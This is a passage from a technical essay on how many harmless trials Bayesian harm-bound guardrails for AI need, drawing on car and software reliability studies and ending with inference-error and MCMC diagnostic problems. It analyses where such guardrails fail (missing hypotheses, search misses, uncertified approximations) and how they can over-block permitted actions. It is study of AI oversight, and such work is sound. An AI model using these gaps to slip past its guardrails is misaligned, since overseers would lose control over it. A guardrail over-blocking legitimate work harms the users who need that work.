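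When a guardrail wrongly allows clean-ups, files go missing and the theories that predicted the losses gain weight, but wrongly blocking clean-ups produces no evidence of the mistake. Lowering the threshold makes wrongful blocks even harder to correct, because an action then needs more trials and the system can do fewer things that might supply them.

Besides a mentor, another outside source of trials is the record of clean-ups that people did earlier. But administrators presumably left alone any files that looked risky, so the lack of harm in that record doesn't rule out a theory in which only those files are dangerous to clean up.

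Evidence from similar actions can replace trials of the action itself when every plausible theory connects the actions. In the bandit, where one list of features applies to all ten arms, pulling a safe, low-reward arm can show that a feature doesn't count toward the reward, which lowers the estimated danger of a higher-reward arm with the same feature. The agent also sees the size of every reward, which is much more informative than knowing only whether the bandit exploded. Suppose an arm's average reward is 1, a false theory predicts an average of 2, and the bandit explodes if a reward exceeds 4. Each observed reward then gives about 28 times as much evidence against the false theory as the absence of an explosion does. In the company's case, near misses might provide similar extra evidence, such as when a clean-up removed a needed file but someone found it in the bin.

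This works in the bandit because the agent starts out certain that no arm is an exception. If it also considered it plausible that the third arm explodes regardless of its features, no number of pulls on the other nine would rule that theory out. A designer can reasonably give such exceptions a low prior, since they are more complicated than general rules. If the prior is low enough, the theory never enters the plausible set and the action is allowed, but the guarantee then gives no protection if the exception is real.

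### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before anyone proposed harm bounds for AI. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing. The observer should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. For even odds on a billion hours, the observer must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the claim before testing begins.

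Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed.

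In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three again, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent lower than human drivers', it would take about 5 billion miles to show the improvement, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

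*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This problem has little effect on the estimates here. The 275 million figure comes from the binomial distribution, and the 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, enough for the Gaussian approximation to be tolerably accurate.

Fleets have grown since Kalra and Paddock assumed a small one. According to EVwire, a trade publication, the March 2026 safety update from the robotaxi company Waymo covered more than 220 million miles with no human driver, and the company now adds more than 4 million a week. At that pace, the total would pass 275 million about 14 weeks later. Those 275 million miles would show parity with human drivers only if nobody had died and neither the cars nor the conditions had changed in ways that mattered. By the same method,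 a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reaching the 11 billion miles at Waymo's current pace would still take more than 50 years.

More common harms are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer such crashes in Atlanta over just 5.4 million miles. For harms like these, a system can be tested and put to use within a reasonable time. But Waymo had to begin driverless service before it could collect this evidence, and a guardrail that required proof about deaths first would have kept a human at the wheel throughout.

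Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and suggest that society could set less stringent requirements for some systems, at least early in their operational life. Society would then decide openly how much risk to accept. For a harm bound, this would mean starting with a higher C and lowering it as the record grew. The company could allow clean-ups after 1,000 harmless trials and learn from actual use, but the first files would be at greater risk than later ones.

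### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything people know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include that knowledge. An assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, but may be able to justify a limited statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after testing. When no deaths have occurred, this prior puts the remaining 10 per cent of belief right at the claimed limit on the death rate, which is where the most stubborn theory was in the clean-up example.

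Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing parity with human drivers at 95 per cent confidence takes 69 million fatality-free miles with 90 per cent prior confidence, and 476 million with 10 per cent. The method is conservative about what the assessor leaves unstated, so its answers become less pessimistic as the assessor states more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that these answers converge on the ordinary Bayesian answer as the prior becomes fully specified.

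Prior confidence helps only while no deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the cars' death rate is 20 per cent below that of human drivers, compared with about 6 billion for ordinary Bayesian methods. If the assessor has only stated a belief that the cars meet a certain goal, no amount of driving, even without deaths, will support a claim that they do better than that goal.

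Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far evidence from a similar setting can replace new trials. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required.

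That last figure looks absurd, but it arises because the remaining 20 per cent of belief can go to a case in which the car is almost perfect in the first city and just misses the standard in the second. A clean record in the first city favours that case over the one in which the car is very good in both, so beyond a certain point a longer clean record there *increases* the testing needed in the second. The assessor was also entitled to strong confidence in the car's design for the first city, but has only the comparison between the cities to rely on for the second. The suspicion about the second city resembles the theory that makes one arm of the bandit an exception, and small doubts about similarity can be just as great an obstacle.

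A related problem arises when repeated trials of the same action are not independent. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor who allows for correlation can become *less* confident as successes accumulate. One explanation is that an unbroken run of successes may mean the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions. If the company's billion trials all used the same kind of file, they would provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials.

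### What can replace trials

Developers know something about how a car or an AI system works before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's question, argues that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence before the first journey. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove. A defender of harm bounds could say that prior knowledge, simulation and mathematical proof will supply most of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from trials.

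Prior knowledge is most convincing when it concerns something simple. Zhao and colleagues point out that the part of a car that brings it to a safe stop may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a developer's last ten products all met an extreme standard, the eleventh has about a 92 per cent chance of meeting it under Laplace's rule, even if the products are comparable.

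Prior knowledge also helps a worst-case harm rule much less than it helps conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers give the dangerous theory a prior of only 10 per cent, the rule needs a lower cut-off to cover it, as with the hospital's rare allergy, and this largely cancels the advantage of the lower prior. However small the prior, a rule with a 5 per cent failure allowance still needs about 3/C harmless trials before it can dismiss the theory. The following table applies this to the human fatality rate.

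| Method and starting assumption | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 90% confidence in the design | 69 million |
| Kalra and Paddock, no prior knowledge | 275 million |
| Worst-case harm rule, 10% prior on the dangerous theory | about 285 million |
| Zhao and colleagues, 10% confidence in the design | 476 million |
| Worst-case harm rule, 1,024 equally likely theories | about 910 million |

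Getting below 3/C requires leaving the dangerous theory out of the guarantee. Leaving it out relies on a judgement about weights, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

Simulation can supply a very large number of trials. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 one developer had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on real roads. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very extensive testing feasible, but add that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the results. A theory that the simulator leaves out the real cause of harm predicts the same simulated results as the truth, so a billion simulated trials leave its odds unchanged. Simulation is therefore a good substitute for real trials when people understand the surroundings well and are unsure only how the system will behave in them. The company could copy a server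 and run clean-ups on the copy all night, which would reveal faults in the command but not whether a file that looks worthless is the only record of a contract.

A proof can rule out a theory entirely, while a trial can only make it less likely. Suppose the company replaces its clean-up command with one that moves files to an archive, and engineers prove that the new command never erases anything. If the proof holds for the real machines, the risk from the command is zero and stays zero however often the system uses it. Littlewood and Strigini describe proof as evidence for the "probability of perfection". Being 99 per cent sure that a command is perfect keeps the lifetime risk below 1 per cent, even over a billion uses. But a worst-case guardrail would still count the possibility of a flawed proof in full, because its weight of 1 per cent is far above a cut-off of 0.00005.

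It is also hard to say how much confidence a proof justifies, because it applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Proof looks most promising for harms that people can define inside a computer, such as erasing a file or exceeding a spending limit. It can do much less for medical advice, where the harm depends on a patient's body.

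Designers can also add safeguards so that no single component has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. If a backup can restore 99 in 100 lost files, the company can allow clean-ups a risk of one in a million instead of one in 100 million, and the number of trials needed falls from a billion to 10 million. This calculation assumes that the backup and the clean-up command fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A backup on a disconnected disk is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a clean-up command, but a second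 AI system checking the first one's work might well make the same mistakes.

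## How the cost grows as more hypotheses are admitted

All these trial counts hold only if the guardrail's theories include the true one. The company can run a billion harmless clean-ups and still have no guarantee if its system never considered the way clean-ups really do damage. This is a reason to use a wide *space* of theories, meaning the set of theories the system gives some prior weight. But prior weights have to add up to 1, so the true theory usually starts with less weight in a wider space. As with the hospital's rare allergy, including a true theory with a lower prior requires a lower plausibility cut-off, alpha, which lets in more theories that predict harm.

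Bengio and colleagues show that a system can fail to learn the true risk if it considers too few hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Each head shifts weight to the first hypothesis and each tail shifts it back, so the balance between them drifts at random. However many flips the system observes, it keeps becoming almost certain of one hypothesis and later almost certain of the other. If heads meant harm, a guardrail would repeatedly estimate the risk at about 10 per cent when it was really 50.

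### How many theories the plausible set can hold

The plausible set is always finite, even in an infinite space. Bengio and colleagues derive this from the rule for entering the set. Since each new member holds at least a fraction alpha of the running total, it multiplies that total by at least 1/(1 − alpha). The total starts at p, the weight of the leading theory, and cannot exceed 1. For a set of N theories, p × (1/(1 − alpha))^(N − 1) is therefore at most 1, which gives

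N ≤ 1 + ln(1/p) / (−ln(1 − alpha)).

The set can never have more than 1/alpha members. The guardrail ranks theories by weight, so every member weighs at least as much as the last one, and the last one has at least a fraction alpha of the set's total weight. If alpha is 0.1, the set can hold at most ten theories. A looser limit of 22 comes from also assuming that the leading theory has a weight of 0.1.

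These limits are useful at high cut-offs but not at the low ones the guarantee requires. With the exploding bandit's 1,024 equally likely theories and a failure allowance of 5 per cent, alpha has to be below about 0.00005. If the leading theory again has a weight of 0.1, the formula allows about 47,000 theories and the simpler limit about 20,000, so neither excludes any of the 1,024. Adding more theories does not help, because with equal priors and the same allowance the simpler limit is always at least 20 times the number of theories. The formula guarantees that at least one of the 1,024 is excluded only when the leading theory has more than about 95 per cent of the weight, and at 99 per cent it still allows about 200.

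The actual set can be much smaller than the limits, because they allow for the case where the remaining weight is spread evenly over many theories. How small it gets depends on whether the data can distinguish between the theories.

### Theories that data can refute

In the clean-up example, ruling out a false theory that puts the risk just above the harm threshold C takes about ln(1/alpha)/C harmless trials. The number of theories affects this count only through the logarithm. The table assumes equal priors, a 5 per cent failure allowance and a threshold of one in 10,000.

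| Theories in the space | Highest cut-off, alpha | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 53,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.00005 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.00000005 | 170,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000000005 | 240,000 |

Making the hypothesis space a million times larger adds about 14/C trials, or 140,000 here, which is well worth it if the added hypotheses include the true theory.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, ran a small experiment in which the data could refute every false theory. Their system learns to imitate a mentor, a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the mentor. The system forms a plausible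 set of these models the same way the harm bound does. It then gives each recommendation the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

The cut-off was 10^−14, nearly 200 million times lower than each model's prior. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the system asked the mentor an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Most steps involved no recommendation, so the mentor still handled about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

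That number is close to the logarithmic estimate. If a model confuses 1/3 with 2/3 for a client, each answer about that client lowers the model's log-odds by about 0.23 on average. Going from even odds to 10^−14 therefore takes about 140 answers, or 420 for three clients. A cut-off a million times lower would add only about 180 questions across all three.

The limit that Cohen and colleagues can prove is far worse. It applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and is about 2 × 10^50 for this experiment. It grows with the cube of 1/alpha, and because alpha must shrink with the true model's prior, doubling the hypothesis space multiplies the limit by about 16. They call this a weakness and do not know whether a better limit exists.

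Part of the gap exists because the proof has to cover sets of hypotheses in which each piece of evidence rules out very little. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case where one model disagrees with the truth only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on, so that the data exclude the models one at a time. The company would face something similar if it had a million folders and took seriously, for each one, the theory that clean-ups are dangerous in that folder alone. A harmless trial in one folder would then count against only one theory, and the company would need a full set of trials in every folder. The number of trials needed grows logarithmically with the number of theories only when the same trials count against all the alarming ones.

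### Theories that fit everything so far

Some theories, like the tenth committee member's, differ from the true theory only in what they predict about an action that hasn't been tried. Until someone tries that action, new data won't change the odds between these theories and the true one.

Cohen and Hutter rely on such theories to make their pessimistic agent safe. Their main safety theorem is that, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an event that has not happened before, although the mentor might. The proof alters the true theory so that all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the two theories make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the altered theory in its set. Because causing the event would be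 worth nothing under that theory, the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

The theorem is attractive because the designer does not have to describe the event or even know that it would be bad. For the same reason, the same proof applies equally to good events, such as a system curing a disease for the first time. The theory that prevents an unforeseen disaster has the same form as the one that prevents an unforeseen success, and better inference cannot distinguish them while the data contain neither event.

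Admitting more hypotheses makes a pessimistic system less useful. The theorem covers every event that programs of a chosen computational power can recognise. Allowing more powerful programs protects against subtler disasters, but it also adds hypotheses in which subtler novelties are disastrous.

However, the agent has to be more pessimistic for some events than for others. The less prior weight the altered theory has relative to the true one, the more pessimistic the agent must be to keep it in the set. At any fixed level of pessimism, the agent will therefore ignore some of these theories, and the prior determines which.

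### What a simplicity prior can keep out

The usual way to give strange theories less weight is to penalise them for being complicated. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Its prior allows theories of any length but halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. They argue that this will suppress theories with hidden agendas, since even 10 extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

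A simplicity prior excludes very little when the cut-off is low enough for the guarantee. A factor of 1,024 greatly reduces a theory's effect on an average, but a worst-case rule can have a cut-off of 0.00005, and a theory with a thousandth of the truth's weight is well above that. Suppose the true theory takes L bits, so that its prior is about 2^−L. With a failure allowance of 5 per cent, the cut-off, alpha, has to be below a twentieth of that prior. Suppose also that an alarming theory copies the true one and adds an exception k bits long. Once the data have ruled out all other theories, the alarming theory has about 2^−k of the weight, so it falls below the cut-off only if k is at least about L + 5.

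So the guardrail can exclude an exception only if the exception takes more bits to describe than the entire true theory. If it takes 10,000 bits to describe how the company's servers work, the guardrail has to include a short exception for files whose names begin with Q, and even an exception that takes 9,000 bits.

Cohen and colleagues suggest collecting data from the mentor first and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. If the true theory has half the weight by then, the cut-off can rise to nearly 2.5 per cent, which excludes exceptions of six bits or more. This is a large improvement, and it requires only data that the system would probably need anyway. But, as with the exception for the bandit's third arm, the company then has no guarantee if files beginning with Q really are dangerous. Most people would take that risk with file names, but it is harder to accept for a new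 drug, where the guardrail may be there to catch just such a rare exception.

The length of an exception also depends on the language in which the system writes its theories. An exception about file names is short in a language with a symbol for "file name" and long in one where the idea must be defined from more basic symbols. Switching languages changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but that amount could be thousands of bits when the designer's decision depends on six. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open in the Scientist AI paper, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for making it.

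A simplicity prior can even favour a false theory that predicts harm over the true one. "Deleting any file is harmful" is shorter than the truth, which has to distinguish files that people need from files they don't. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One short theory can also rule out a great many actions. For example, "every kind of action first tried after 2026 is harmful" fits every record made before 2027.

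### Can anyone check that the true theory is included?

Researchers call the assumption that the space contains the true theory *realizability*. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the harm bound, argues that nobody can verify this assumption independently of the guarantee it supports. Confirming that some theory in the space is right about everything relevant to harm would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much the same problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The commentary adds that if the assumption fails, the theorem provides no weaker guarantee.

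One reply is to choose a space wide enough that it almost certainly includes the true theory. Cohen and Hutter point out that their results allow a space containing essentially every theory a computer could simulate, and they consider that large enough to make it safe to assume the true theory is included. Nobody then has to check, unless the world does something no computer could simulate even in principle.

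But this answers only half of the objection, because the cut-off depends on the true theory's weight, which the designer still has to estimate. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting alpha a few orders of magnitude below this weight but say they cannot offer general guidance on estimating it. If the designer assumes that the true theory takes at most 1,000 bits and it actually takes 1,100, the cut-off is too high by a factor of 2^100.

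A very wide hypothesis space is also of little use if the system cannot search it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. For Scientist AI, they suggest starting the system with every existing scientific theory, so that it at least does not overlook ideas people have already had. That seems sensible, but it helps least with unprecedented harms, for which people may not have a theory.

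The commentary is right that the theorem has no fallback when the true theory is missing, but a guardrail might still work tolerably well. For each dangerous action, it only needs the plausible set to include a theory, even a false one, under which the danger is at least as high as it really is. Suppose the company's theories give the risk of a clean-up in steps of one in 10,000, and the true risk falls between two steps. None of the theories is exactly right, but the next step up is only slightly too cautious, and the data would take a long time to rule it out. Overcaution therefore provides some protection that the proof does not count. This protection can fail, as in the fair coin example, where the pessimistic theory repeatedly loses nearly all its weight.

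Cohen and colleagues think a similar result may hold for imitation. If the best available approximation to the mentor rarely causes a certain kind of disaster, plausibly the imitator will rarely cause it too. They have not proved this. They also concede that realizability is infeasible in many settings because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

### Doubt about what counts as harm

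Theories can agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is harmful. If the company forbids its system to destroy an irreplaceable file, it may be unclear whether a file counts as destroyed when a blurry scan of it survives. Bengio and colleagues want the posterior to also cover such ambiguities, which multiplies the number of theories. Combining 1,024 theories about the servers with 50 readings of the rule gives 51,200 theories, so the cut-off has to fall fiftyfold. For theories that trials can refute, this adds only about 4/C trials. But watching what happens to files does not reveal what the company meant, so the trials cannot rule out any of the 50 readings.

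In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail estimate the probability that an output violates *at least one* plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and reject the output if that probability is too high. Elsewhere they describe taking the expected probability of harm across interpretations, which can give a very different answer. If an action clearly violates one of 50 equally plausible interpretations and satisfies the other 49, its expected probability of harm is 2 per cent, but the probability that it violates at least one interpretation is 100 per cent.

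Checking every reading can block many acceptable actions even if each reading is fairly accurate. Suppose each of the 50 readings wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable actions. If their mistakes are independent, an acceptable action passes all 50 with probability 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the other 64 per cent. That share can be much lower if the mistakes overlap.

| How the mistakes of the 50 readings overlap | Acceptable actions blocked |
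|---|---|
| No two readings flag the same action | 100% |
| Independent | 64% |
| Half of each reading's mistakes common to all, the rest independent | 40% |
| Five independent groups of ten identical readings | 10% |
| All readings identical | 2% |

Real readings would probably overlap heavily, since they are all interpretations of the same sentence and would give the same result in most ordinary cases. Fifty nearly identical readings would block few more actions than one, but they would also offer little protection if the interpretation they share is wrong. A developer could measure the overlap by running all the readings on past actions that people have judged acceptable and counting how many actions at least one reading flags.

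The mistakes can also overlap less than chance would suggest, because some readings conflict. Say a customer asks the company to erase her records. On one reading of "harm", erasing them is harmful because it destroys irreplaceable files, while on another, keeping them against her wishes is harmful because it violates her privacy. A guardrail that has to satisfy both readings will reject both options, even though the company has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that where abstaining is itself risky, the threshold needs separate analysis and an acting system needs a conservative default.

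Doubt about meaning is in one respect easier to reduce than doubt about an untried action, because people can say what they meant. If each yes-or-no question rules out half the remaining readings, six questions are enough to get from 50 readings to one. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the definition of harm as a normative decision that humans should make, and they would let people express it in natural language. In practice, the answers will be ambiguous too, and people within a company may disagree. Even so, a few questions about archives, copies and customer requests would probably remove more false blocks than a million further trials.

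Settling the meaning completely would still leave some false blocks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite piece of text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for some perfectly precise rules, such as a rule against writing programs that run forever, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. For such a rule, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

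The theorem does not give the share of permitted outputs that the guard must block, and infinitely many outputs could still be a tiny fraction of the total. It also does not strictly apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, since someone could in principle list every possible output and mark the forbidden ones. Nobody could make such a list in practice, so a guard for a rule about whether programs stop would still have to block some programs only because it could not tell whether they would.

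## The extra margin needed for errors in inference

The trial counts so far assume that the guardrail uses every theory's exact posterior weight. A real guardrail would have to approximate the weights, and the gap between its approximation and the exact posterior is its *inference error*. Bengio and colleagues list correcting conservatively for such errors as an open problem. They also warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

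The natural correction is to treat any figure that might be too low as if it is too low. How much usefulness this loses depends on which figure is wrong and in what way. Nobody appears to have published these losses, so those below are original calculations from the definitions of the bounds.

### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a guardrail uses the posterior average, and its computed average can be wrong by up to e. To ensure that the exact average is below the harm threshold, C, the guardrail must require a computed average below C − e. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a margin of this sort. In the hospital example, where C is 0.01 and the average for the painkiller is 0.00408, the guardrail allows the drug if e is 0.005 but blocks it if e is 0.006. If e is 0.01 or more, the guardrail blocks every drug.

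On the company's servers, where the threshold C is one in a million, an e of 0.005 is 5,000 times too large. Further harmless clean-ups would not help, because only better computation reduces e. When e is smaller than C, the number of harmless trials needed rises moderately at first and then steeply as e approaches C. It doubles when e is half of C and is multiplied by ten when e is nine tenths of C.

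The worst-case rule has much less room for additive errors in the theories' weights. Its guarantee depends on the true theory's weight staying above its prior times the failure allowance, delta. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a delta of 5 per cent, that threshold is about 0.00005. If a computed weight can be off by that much, the true theory's computed weight can be zero, and no plausibility cut-off above zero is sure to keep it in the set. An error of 0.001, which would be excellent for most statistical work, is about 20 times the threshold.

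As the inference error e grows, usefulness fails before the guarantee does. A false theory that the data have completely refuted can still have a computed weight of e, while the true theory's can be as low as 0.00005 − e. Once e passes 0.000025, the refuted theory can outrank the true one, so no cut-off is guaranteed both to keep the true theory and to drop the refuted one.

Errors that multiply the weights require far fewer extra trials. If every computed weight is within a factor r of the exact one, dividing the cut-off, alpha, by r restores the guarantee. A false theory's odds then have to fall by a further factor of r, which takes about ln(r)/C more harmless trials. If the approximation also overstates the false theory's weight by r, it takes another ln(r)/C or so. With the usual requirement of about 10/C trials, a tenfold error in the weights increases the number of trials by 23 to 46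 per cent, and a thousandfold error increases it by 70 to 140 per cent.

These figures apply only to theories that trials can refute. A lower cut-off admits more of the theories that trials can't refute, such as the exception for files beginning with Q. Dividing alpha by 1,000 admits exceptions about ten bits longer, which are about a thousand times as numerous.

The guardrail can also miscalculate how much harm a theory predicts, even if it has the theory's weight right. A theory about the company's servers implies some probability that a clean-up destroys a file, but the guardrail may have to simulate the clean-up to estimate that probability. If the estimate can be too low by a factor of ten, the guardrail needs a threshold of C/10, which requires ten times as many trials. An additive error of h lowers the threshold to C − h, as it does for the average.

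Taking the maximum makes random errors in these estimates worse. If 1,000 theories predict the same risk and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. Simulation can reduce the errors, but rare harms require many runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk under one theory is below one in a million takes about 3 million simulated clean-ups without a loss. Doing this for 1,024 theories, to approve a single action, takes about 3 billion.

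The remaining error is a failed search, in which the guardrail never finds the most alarming plausible theory. Its bound is then too low, and the calculation doesn't show by how much. If a search overlooks the patient's allergy, for example, it returns a bound of 0.002 instead of 0.3, and the action passes a threshold of C = 0.005. Lowering the threshold enough to cover that mistake would mean dividing C by 150. No positive threshold is low enough to cover every such mistake, because the missing theory could make harm certain.

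A better search helps more than a wider margin. If the hospital's system draws theories at random by posterior weight, it finds the allergy theory in about one of every 100 draws. If it draws them in proportion to weight multiplied by probability of harm, it finds the allergy theory in nearly three of every four. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related method, which concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring theories. This method has to run again for each proposed action, while the agent waits.

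When theories are explicit enough for a computer to multiply each one's prior by the probability it gave to the data, their relative weights are exact, and a failure of search is dangerous only if it overlooks an alarming theory. Overlooking a high-weight, reassuring theory makes the running total of weights too small, which lets extra theories into the plausible set. The guardrail then becomes more cautious than necessary, but it still includes every plausible theory it has found.

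The table compares the costs for a threshold of one in 10,000, with 1,024 equally likely theories and a delta of 5 per cent.

| Error | Correction | Effect on harmless trials | Limit of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average off by up to e | Lower C to C − e | Twice as many when e is half of C | Nothing passes when e reaches C |
| Weights off by up to e | Lower alpha | 7% more when e is 0.000012 | Clearing actions becomes uncertain at 0.000025, and the guarantee fails at 0.00005 |
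| Weights off by a factor of 10 | Divide alpha by 10 | 23–46% more | More irrefutable theories enter |
| Harm estimates off by a factor of 10 | Divide C by 10 | Ten times as many | None, but the trials may be unaffordable |
| Search misses the most alarming theory | No adequate margin | Does not apply | The bound can be too low by any amount |

Whether a guardrail can tolerate an error therefore depends more on the kind of error than on its size. It can still work when every weight is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but not when the true theory's weight has an absolute error of 0.00005.

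### Which errors can anyone certify?

Most approximations of a posterior come from one of three methods. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves from theory to theory so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its weight. *Variational inference* chooses the closest match to the posterior from a family of simpler distributions. *Amortized inference* trains a neural network to produce an approximate posterior for whatever data it receives. The training is slow, but the trained network is fast to use. Bengio and colleagues think amortized inference is the most plausible choice for a guardrail, perhaps with help from MCMC.

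Certificates for these methods can be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. Suppose an approximation leaves out the hospital's allergy theory and divides its 1 per cent of the weight between the other two theories in proportion to their existing weights. The following table shows the size of this error on several common measures. Total variation is the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to any group of theories.

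| Measure of error | Value when the allergy theory is missing |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior | 0.01 |
| Largest factor by which any theory is too heavy | 1.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the approximation | infinite |
| Largest factor by which any theory is too light | infinite |

A safety guarantee needs a limit on how much the approximation can underweight the true theory. Variational inference usually minimises the divergence from the approximation to the posterior. That divergence is only 0.01 here, even though acting on the approximation would poison an allergic patient.

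*From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) bounds the more useful divergence, from the posterior to the approximation, for a flexible form of variational inference. It then converts this bound to total variation using Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence. A designer of a worst-case guardrail should skip that conversion. Suppose the true theory's weight is 0.00005 and the approximation must keep at least half of it. The conversion guarantees this only if the divergence is below about one in a billion. Applying the divergence directly to the true theory's weight gives the same guarantee with a divergence of about nine in a million, nearly 8,000 times as much.

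Even nine in a million is a demanding limit, and the theorem does not show that a given system meets it. The bound includes an approximation error, which depends on how well the chosen family can match the exact posterior. This is hard to know because nobody can compute the exact posterior.

Practitioners usually check MCMC by running several chains from different starting points and seeing whether they agree. The standard statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value near 1 counts as a pass. But theories can form separate clusters, or modes, with almost no weight in between. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) notes that chains can each look well mixed while together missing a mode or giving it the wrong weight. If every chain starts among theories in which a drug is safe, they may all agree because none has reached the theories that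 include the allergy.

Better diagnostics cannot fully solve this. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that when targets differ only in a certain region, a diagnostic based on a simulation's output has a nontrivial chance of approving an inaccurate simulation as well as an accurate one. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of diagnostics can certify convergence, even with more chains, longer chains or better tests. With further assumptions, Matsui Smola does obtain a bound on the remaining error that stays valid however long the run continues.

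The same paper shows that undetected bias caps the effective sample size a finite checklist can certify. This is a serious problem for rare theories. A theory with a weight of 0.00005 has about a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 independent draws, in which case its estimated weight is zero. Estimating its weight to within about 10 per cent takes about 2 million draws. If the checklist can certify only 100,000, running the chain for longer won't raise that limit.

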